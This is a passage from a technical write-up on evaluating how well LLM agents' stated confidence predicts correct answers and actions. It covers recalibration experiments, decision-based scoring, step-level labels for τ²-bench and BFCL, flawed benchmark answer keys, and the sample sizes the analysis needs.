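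Chhikara stored all these answers and replayed them twice under the same rule. The model answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise searches again. If its confidence is still too low after three searches, it declines or passes the question on. One replay used the stated confidences, and the other used the same confidences recalibrated by isotonic regression, which was fitted on separate questions that the models had answered without evidence. Because the answers and passages were identical in both replays, only the confidence numbers could change the result.

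Each cell in the table gives the result with stated confidence, then with recalibrated confidence. The last column shows results for a policy that always answers after three searches, regardless of confidence.

| Model and dataset | Right, of all questions (%) | Right, of those answered (%) | Answered (%) | Searches per question | Always three searches: right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1 → 46.3 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 55.7 | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0 |
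| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7 → 78.7 | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9 → 75.9 | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9 → 3.3 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6 → 28.9 | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7 → 38.8 | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3 |

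Recalibration made the agent's answers more reliable in every case, but it also made the agent answer less often and search more. Accuracy over all questions rose on HotpotQA and fell on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, Mistral used nearly three searches per question and answered only 7.3% of them, although it would have been right 54.9% of the time if it had answered after the third search. That caution could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer is very harmful, but the study doesn't assign penalties to errors or refusals.

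Part of the problem is that the recalibration curve stopped fitting as evidence arrived. Before any search, it cut ECE from between 0.26 and 0.44 to about 0.02. After three searches, it raised ECE for all three models, for example from 0.15 to 0.23 for Mistral. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with using one curve for every step.

A better curve would still not settle whether an agent should search, because confidence estimates whether the current answer is right, while the value of searching depends on whether the next passages would change that answer. An agent can have a confidence of 0.4 on two questions when the next passage contains the one fact missing for the first, but the search will never find the fact needed for the second.

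On average, another batch of passages corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time, a net gain of 14.1 points. Chhikara doesn't break these figures down by confidence, so we can't tell whether low confidence would have identified the questions that benefited. A real search would probably gain less, because the fixed batches included the passages that the datasets mark as containing the answer.

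### Judging confidence by the decisions it improves

These results support scoring confidence by its consequences. An operator wants fewer wrong refunds without too many questions or handovers, and better calibration doesn't guarantee either. An evaluator could assign a penalty to each kind of error and each intervention, let the agent's confidence drive its decisions, and report the average result. Errors in confidence would then affect the result only if they changed a decision, and those near the threshold for a high-stakes action would weigh heavily.

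The drawback is that such a score also depends on things other than the agent's confidence. In Chhikara's replays, the threshold of 0.7 influenced the results as much as the confidence values did. Handing a task over to staff also looks worthless if they are badly trained. An agent that reports 0.99 for everything above the threshold and 0.01 for everything below it makes the same decisions as a well-calibrated one, but its numbers become useless as soon as the operator's costs change.

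The Brier score partly bridges the two approaches. Suppose an operator lets the agent act whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold $c$, loses $c$ if the agent then fails, and loses $1-c$ by stopping an agent that would have succeeded. With these losses, $c$ is the right threshold for an honest forecast. Averaging the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, for a forecast $p$ and outcome $y$, gives

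$$\int_0^1\Bigl[c\,\mathbf{1}\{p>c,\ y=0\}+(1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\le c,\ y=1\}\Bigr]dc=\tfrac12(p-y)^2.$$

The Brier score is therefore twice the average decision loss across all possible thresholds. This makes it a reasonable choice for a public benchmark, whose designers don't know who will use the results. It is less suitable for an operator who issues refunds, because the relevant thresholds, those above 0.99, make up only a hundredth of the range.

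It seems better for a benchmark to record and score the agent's confidence first, then report its decisions separately, along with the penalties used to score them. Other researchers can apply their own thresholds and penalties to stored confidences, as Chhikara did, but they can't recover confidences from a published decision score. An operator choosing an agent for one known job needs that flexibility less and can reasonably give the decision results more weight.

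## Re-analysing τ²-bench and BFCL for fine-grained calibration

Neither τ²-bench nor BFCL measures an agent's confidence, but an evaluator can do so without building a new benchmark. The evaluator runs the existing tasks, collects the agent's confidence at each step, and derives step labels from the files the benchmarks already use for grading. None of the studies described so far has carried out this whole procedure, though several have tested parts of it.

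| Part of the procedure | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulated customer | All three τ²-bench domains | Repeating some tasks with a second simulated customer |
| Confidence from a separate call | Once per run, after the agent's last action | At every step, before the action takes effect |
| Labels from the benchmark's own files | Grades for whole tasks | Labels for single steps |
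| Grouping steps by type | Predicting failure from reads and writes | Measuring calibration for each type |
| Continuation rollouts | Question answering (HotpotQA) | τ²-bench |
| Resampling by task | Whole-run scores on τ²-bench and BFCL | Step-level scores |

### The task version and the simulated customer

The labels depend on the exact tasks, so the evaluator should start from a corrected version and record which one. τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026, adds a banking domain and voice conversations. It also corrects more than 75 tasks in the airline, retail and banking domains, according to the repository that hosts Yao and colleagues' benchmark and its successors. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains, so banking has about 97 if the other three still total 278.

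The software saves the results of every run. Its documentation covers which checks count towards a task's reward and how to inspect whether the agent's actions were correct. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, says on its *τ-Bench leaderboard* that each entry links to complete trajectories, so researchers may not need new runs for some agents. They would still have to ask the same model for its confidence afterwards.

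For new runs, every agent should face the same simulated customer, with the same model version, instructions and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Bouchard and Chauhan used GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0. A temperature of 0 reduces variation between runs but doesn't prevent mistakes, and a customer that misreads its instructions once may do so in every trial. Repeating perhaps a fifth of the tasks with a different model as the customer would show whether the calibration results change.

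BFCL avoids this problem because its user messages are fixed in advance. But if an agent asks a sensible question, the next scripted message may not answer it, so BFCL is a poor test of whether the agent was right to ask.

### Asking for confidence without changing the run

If an agent writes a confidence number in its reply, the number stays in its history and may affect what it does next. The evaluator can avoid this by asking for the probability in a separate call, so that the question and answer stay out of the agent's history. After the agent writes an action and before the software carries it out, the evaluator sends the same model a copy of the conversation and the proposed action, along with the question.

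At each step, the evaluator should ask in separate calls whether the action is correct, given the policy and what the agent knows so far, and whether the whole task will pass within the step limit. At 15 steps per task, this takes 8,340 calls for τ²-bench's 278 tasks.

Bouchard and Chauhan's self-assessments already worked this way, but only at the end of a run. As in those assessments, the evaluator should withhold the customer's hidden instructions at every step, since a confidence estimate based on them would be useless to a real operator.

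A programming mistake could still add the extra question to the agent's history. The best check is to log every request sent to the agent and confirm that none contains the question or its answer. Comparing success rates with and without the extra calls is a much weaker check. With 278 tasks in each condition and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a real change of five points could easily go unnoticed. The evaluator should still compare success rates, run lengths and the share of steps that change the database, because a large difference in any of them would reveal a fault.

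### Labels from the benchmarks' own files

The grading files can supply labels for several kinds of step, each with a typical mistake.

| Source of the label | Steps it covers | How to compute it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | All tool calls | Mark a call wrong if the tool rejects it | Accepts a forbidden change if the software allows it |
| Reference actions | Mainly writes | Match the tool's name and arguments | Rejects a valid alternative |
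| Database after each write | Writes | Test whether the write brings the database closer to a correct final state | Repeats any error in the reference answer |
| Required information | Some messages | Find the first message that contains the text | Accepts an accidental match |
| Telecom assertions | Repairs | Run the assertions after every step | Blames the agent if the customer ignores good advice |
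| BFCL's checks after each turn | All calls between two user messages | Save each verdict before the grader merges them | Fails later turns because of one early mistake |

The database label takes some extra work. τ²-bench's grader reduces each database to a hash, a short code that shows only whether two databases are identical. The evaluator has to compare them field by field instead. Let $D_t$ be the database after step $t$, and let $D^*_1,\dots,D^*_K$ be the acceptable final databases. The distance to the nearest one is

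$$d_t=\min_{k}\;\#\{\text{fields in which } D_t \text{ and } D^*_k \text{ differ}\}.$$

A write is correct if it lowers this distance and wrong if it raises it. In the rebooking run, the correct final database is the original one, so the distance is zero until step 7, when the forbidden change raises it. A person should review any write that leaves the distance unchanged, such as one that replaces a wrong date with another wrong date. The rule can also fail when a valid plan makes a temporary change and later overwrites it.

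For telecom, which has no single correct database, the evaluator can run the benchmark's assertions after every step and count the remaining faults. A fall in the count shows that a repair worked, but not always which message led to it, because the customer operates the phone.

Few airline tasks require the agent to give the user particular information, and the check for it accepts the required text anywhere in a message. In the retail task where the agent must tell Mei Davis the figure 54.04, an agent that wrongly told her 154.04 would pass this check. If the required information never appears, no single step is clearly at fault, so it seems best to assign the omission to the agent's final message.

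For BFCL, the evaluator has to rerun the grader and save its verdict after each turn. If a run passes its first two turns and fails its third, the evaluator should count two right turns and one wrong one, and leave later turns unlabelled because the third turn's mistake may have affected them. It is natural to compare each verdict with the confidence given just before the agent finishes that turn.

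None of these labels covers statements about policy, such as the false promise in the rebooking run, so a person or a language model has to read those messages.

### Valid alternatives and harmless look-ups

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and published a corrected version. Their examples show how a correct step can be labelled as an error. One airline task accepted only a booking with no checked bags, although the policy also allowed three free ones. In another, the agent could correctly book 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags, but the benchmark accepted only 0. If an agent had added three free bags with 0.9 confidence, that confidence would have been justified, but checks against the database and the reference actions would both have marked the step as wrong. Listing every acceptable final state fixes this problem, and Cuadron and colleagues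 did so for these tasks.

Reference answers can also include unnecessary look-ups. In one airline task, the original answer included two flight searches and a calculation before a simple baggage change. A grading program that required these calls would have marked down an agent for skipping them.

Cuadron and colleagues also measured how much such differences affect success. They compared each run with a successful reference run, counted the extra or missing writes and the extra or missing steps that don't change anything, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from both counts. Across three models, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in retail and 87% to 96% in airline. Each extra or missing non-write step cut them by only 1% to 9% in retail and 4% to 19% in airline. For an agent that normally succeeds 75% of the time, a 90% cut in the odds would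 lower its success rate to about 23%, while a 5% cut would lower it to 74%.

Part of this contrast is built into the benchmark, because the grade depends mainly on the database, which only writes can change. The regression also leaves out the arguments of each call, so cancelling the wrong booking counts the same as cancelling the right one. But it supports the rule that an extra look-up is not wrong just because it's missing from the reference answer. A look-up should be labelled wrong only if the tool rejects it, it fetches the wrong record, or it repeats an earlier call for no reason.

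### Mistakes by the simulated customer

The simulated customer made critical mistakes in 12% to 13% of the airline and retail conversations that people reviewed for τ²-bench. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes a separate audit in which the company found simulated customers that ended conversations too early or lacked some of their constraints. Sierra fixed the cases it found, but some problems probably remain. *τ-Voice*, which tests spoken customer-service agents on 278 tasks, attributes 79% to 90% of failures to the agent, leaving 10% to 21% with other causes.

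Sierra's *tau-bench* repository includes a tool that uses a language model to read each failed run and assign the fault to the customer, the agent or the environment. Sierra warns that these judgements may be inaccurate, so a person should check them before anyone changes a label.

An evaluator who removes failed conversations because of customer errors must also remove successful conversations with such errors. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the customer makes a mistake in 10 of the passes and 10 of the failures. Removing only the 10 failures raises the success rate to 67% (60 of 90), while removing all 20 conversations gives 62.5% (50 of 80). An agent that always reports 70% confidence would look overconfident by about 3 percentage points in the first case and 7.5 in the second, so checking only the failures for customer errors would hide more than half of its overconfidence.

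### Wrong reference answers

Some of τ-bench's reference answers broke the benchmark's own policies. In a retail task, the answer exchanged a product for the identical product, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, it gave the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that correctly refused the certificate would fail the task, and its high confidence in refusing would look like a calibration error.

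The audits found a large number of problems, but they counted different things.

| Audit | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues: highest score the wrong answers allowed | About 70% | About 92% |
| Cuadron and colleagues: instructions without enough detail | 31 of 50 tasks | 53 of 115 tasks |
| Princeton HAL: known problems in grading or task description | 24 of 50 tasks | Not covered |

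The last row comes from *Benchmark*, a page by Princeton HAL, a project that evaluates agents. The project also offers a clean set of the 26 airline tasks that remained after it removed, for example, tasks whose past dates made the requested actions impossible.

With a ceiling of 70%, a flawless agent that always reported a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 0.30 on the airline tasks. The ceiling is only approximate, since two of the agents that Bouchard and Chauhan tested passed 74% of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Either the tasks had changed by then or some agents gave wrong answers that are scored as correct.

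Cuadron and colleagues ran the same models on the original and corrected tasks, averaging three runs in each case.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. If it had reported 0.80 confidence on every task, it would have looked overconfident by 35 points on the original set and by 1 point on the corrected one. The change comes partly from better answer keys and partly from clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier. An evaluator can separate the two effects by grading one set of runs with both the old and the new answers, at least for tasks whose instructions stayed the same.

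The corrections also involve some judgement. In one case, Cuadron and colleagues replaced a direct change of airport with a cancellation and a new booking, partly because they considered the direct change "brittle". A dataset should therefore keep the original answer next to the corrected one. Excluding doubtful tasks, as Princeton HAL did, lowers the risk of wrong labels but leaves only about half of an already small domain.

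### Reading, writing, asking and informing

A single calibration score for all steps would mostly reflect routine ones, so an agent could be badly overconfident on every step that changes the database and still have a good overall score. In Cuadron and colleagues' runs, only 14% to 18% of steps changed the database. If airline conversations average 15 steps, one pass through the 50 tasks gives 750 steps, of which only about 116 would change the database (at the 15.5% they found for Qwen3).

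Four types of step seem enough for customer service.

| Type | Example | How to recognise it | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looks up a reservation | The tool only returns information | Failed calls, then a human check of a sample |
| Writing | Submits a flight change | The tool changes the database | Distance to a correct final database |
| Asking | Asks which date the customer means | The message needs a reply | Human judgement |
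| Informing | Explains a fare rule | The message states a fact, a rule or a result | Required information, then human judgement |

The type of tool separates reading from writing automatically. Messages are harder to classify because one message often does two things. For example, step 4 of the rebooking run makes a false promise and invites a reply. Such a message should count as informing, since only the claim can be false. In telecom, a message that tells the customer to change a phone setting is closer to writing, because it is how the agent changes the phone.

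Using this grouping to study calibration is so far only a proposal. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) finds no existing work on how confidence varies by type of action within tool-use tasks, and plans to study it by using software to cluster actions into six to ten types. Clustering makes sense for benchmarks with hundreds of unrelated tools, but in τ²-bench, fixed rules for assigning types are easier to reproduce. Mao's plan for checking the types would be useful with either method. Three researchers would independently classify 200 actions per benchmark, and the types would be accepted only if Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.6.

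### Rollouts from a sample of checkpoints

The labels so far apply to the current action. To test a forecast for the whole task, the evaluator can compare it with the final reward or, more precisely, with the success rate of continuation rollouts. Running rollouts from every step would cost thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to choose two checkpoints per run. One could be just before the first write, when a warning can still prevent harm, and the other at a random step. Runs without a write can use two random steps. The choice of checkpoints must not depend on the agent's confidence.

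With 60 tasks, two checkpoints per task and 20 continuations per checkpoint, the evaluator needs 2,400 continuations. τ²-bench's published estimate of $40 for 278 tasks is about 14 cents per run, so the total would be at most about $350 with a model priced the same as GPT-4.1.

To restore a checkpoint, the evaluator starts with a fresh database, replays the recorded tool calls and gives the saved messages to both the agent model and the customer model. The customer model also needs its hidden instructions. The agent should run at its usual temperature, because at temperature 0 the continuations would be nearly identical. The repository's step-by-step interface, intended for training agents, may make this procedure easier, but none of the studies described here has tested it on τ²-bench.

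Raghu and colleagues tested this approach on HotpotQA. They kept the confidences from the original run, so every continuation from a checkpoint used the same forecast. Tool errors left about a quarter of their HotpotQA runs without a grade, and could do the same to many continuations on τ²-bench. The evaluator should report results both without these continuations and with them counted as failures.

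The success rate from rollouts, $\hat V$, is itself an estimate, which makes good forecasts look worse than they are. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent reports exactly 0.5, the average squared difference from $\hat V$ with 20 continuations is 0.0125 instead of zero. The evaluator can remove this error on average by subtracting the estimated variance:

$$\text{corrected squared error}=(c-\hat V)^2-\frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{N-1}.$$

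The corrected value can be negative for a single checkpoint, so only its average across checkpoints is meaningful. Without rollouts, the evaluator has one outcome per checkpoint, and the same perfect forecast has a squared error of 0.25. Rollouts therefore make a small sample of checkpoints much more informative.

### How many tasks and failures the analysis needs

If the 50 airline tasks are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has five tasks, so its observed success rate can only be a multiple of 0.2. I can estimate the resulting noise by taking a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidences are at the midpoints of the ten bins.

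Such an agent would still have an average ECE of about 0.15. With 114 tasks, the average is about 0.10. An airline ECE of 0.15 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Three or four bins with equal numbers of tasks are more reasonable for this domain, and the Brier score needs no bins.

Having too few failures makes the AUROC imprecise. In Oh and colleagues' pilot, Kimi-K2.5 passed 96.5% of the 114 telecom tasks, which leaves about four failures. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.25. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.65 would be roughly 0.35 to 0.95. Bouchard and Chauhan's intervals were typically ±0.10 for sets with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and ±0.17 for sets with fewer of either.

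#### Resampling by task

The steps of one run share an outcome, and repeated runs of one task share its difficulty and any error in its answer key. Treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. The evaluator should instead resample whole tasks by drawing 50 airline tasks at random with replacement, including every run and step of each task drawn, and recalculating the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

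To compare two confidence signals, the evaluator should calculate both on each resampled set and look at the difference. Bouchard and Chauhan did this for the airline tasks. The best measure of agreement among runs scored higher than the best self-assessment for all five models, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

#### What repeated trials add

Running each task several times helps less than it seems to. The correlation $\rho$ between two runs of the same task follows from the benchmark's own pass^k scores, because pass^2 is the chance that two runs both succeed:

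$$\rho=\frac{\text{pass}^2-(\text{pass}^1)^2}{\text{pass}^1\,(1-\text{pass}^1)},\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{Tm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of runs per task, and $n_{\text{effective}}$ is the number of independent runs that would estimate the success rate equally well. The AISBench toolkit's guide to τ²-bench includes sample results with five runs per task, which are enough for a rough calculation.

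| Domain | pass^1 | pass^2 | Correlation | Effective runs from five trials of the full domain | Limit with unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 37.0% | 0.64 | 70 of 250 | 78 |
| Retail | 32.2% | 19.1% | 0.40 | 218 of 570 | 283 |
| Telecom | 62.6% | 44.8% | 0.24 | 292 of 570 | 478 |

These correlations come from one model and only 10 to 23 tasks per domain, so other agents could differ a lot. But if the airline figure is even roughly right, no number of repeats can make 50 tasks as informative as 100 independent ones, so adding tasks helps much more than adding trials.

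Repeats are still necessary to test whether confidence separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Only tasks with both passes and failures can be used for this test. When Bouchard and Chauhan ran Qwen2.5-7B four times on each airline task, it failed 31 tasks every time and passed 1 every time, leaving 18 usable tasks.

#### Where failures remain

Published scores roughly indicate how many failures a new study would get. Steel's *tau bench*, which compiles scores from many sources, lists about 70% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in Sierra's own evaluation. It also lists 78% for the newer Claude Opus 5, but doesn't specify the domain or metric. The latest models probably do better. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a collection of task-level results from 31 agents, already marks the benchmark as saturated.

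Voice tasks are harder. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), the success rate of voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The next table converts this and other scores into the expected number of failures per pass.

| Task set and agent | Tasks | Success rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Kimi-K2.5 | 114 | 96.5% | 4 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2.5 | 114 | 44.7% | 63 |
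| Corrected airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 78.9% | 11 |
| Corrected retail, GPT-5 | 115 | 81.4% | 21 |
| BFCL multi-turn, GPT-5.5 | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Voice tasks, 2026 agents | 278 | 67% | 92 |

BFCL looks like the best of these for text agents, although it can't test conversations with a responsive customer. The voice tasks produce plenty of failures, but some come from misheard words, and a text-based confidence question may not suit a speech model. The banking domain is also promising because it gives a strong agent more ways to fail and more reasons to be unsure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has its own version of τ²-bench and describes banking tasks in which the agent must search documents for the policy and some of its tools.

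Telecom could become useful again with more tasks. Running the full pool of 2,285 generated tasks would produce about 80 failures at a 96.5% success rate and cost roughly $330 at the same 14 cents per run. Many of these tasks combine the same faults, so the evaluator should resample groups of related tasks rather than individual tasks.

The evaluator can also use the Stanford results as a baseline, forecasting an agent's success on each task from the share of other agents that passed it. If the agent's own confidence before it starts predicts success no better than this baseline, that confidence may reflect only how hard the task is for agents in general.

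### What a released dataset should contain

Other researchers should be able to change the labels, the metric or the decision rule without rerunning the agents. That requires the following records.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Versions | Benchmark version, task edits, agent and customer models, instructions, temperatures, step limit |
| Trajectory | Every message, tool call and reply in order, and the reason the run ended |
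| Database | State before and after each write |
| Confidence | Step and task probabilities, exact wording of the questions, raw replies, missing answers |
| Step type | Reading, writing, asking or informing, with the rule for mixed messages |
| Step labels | Each automatic label in its own column, and each annotator's label |
| Grades | Every component check, BFCL's verdict for each turn, and the final reward |
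| Known faults | Customer mistakes in passes and failures, original and corrected answers, all acceptable final states |
| Rollouts | Rule for choosing checkpoints, and the result of every continuation |
| Data splits | Task identifiers for fitting and testing, with all runs of a task in the same split |
| Baselines | Forecasts from the base rate, the step count and other agents' results |
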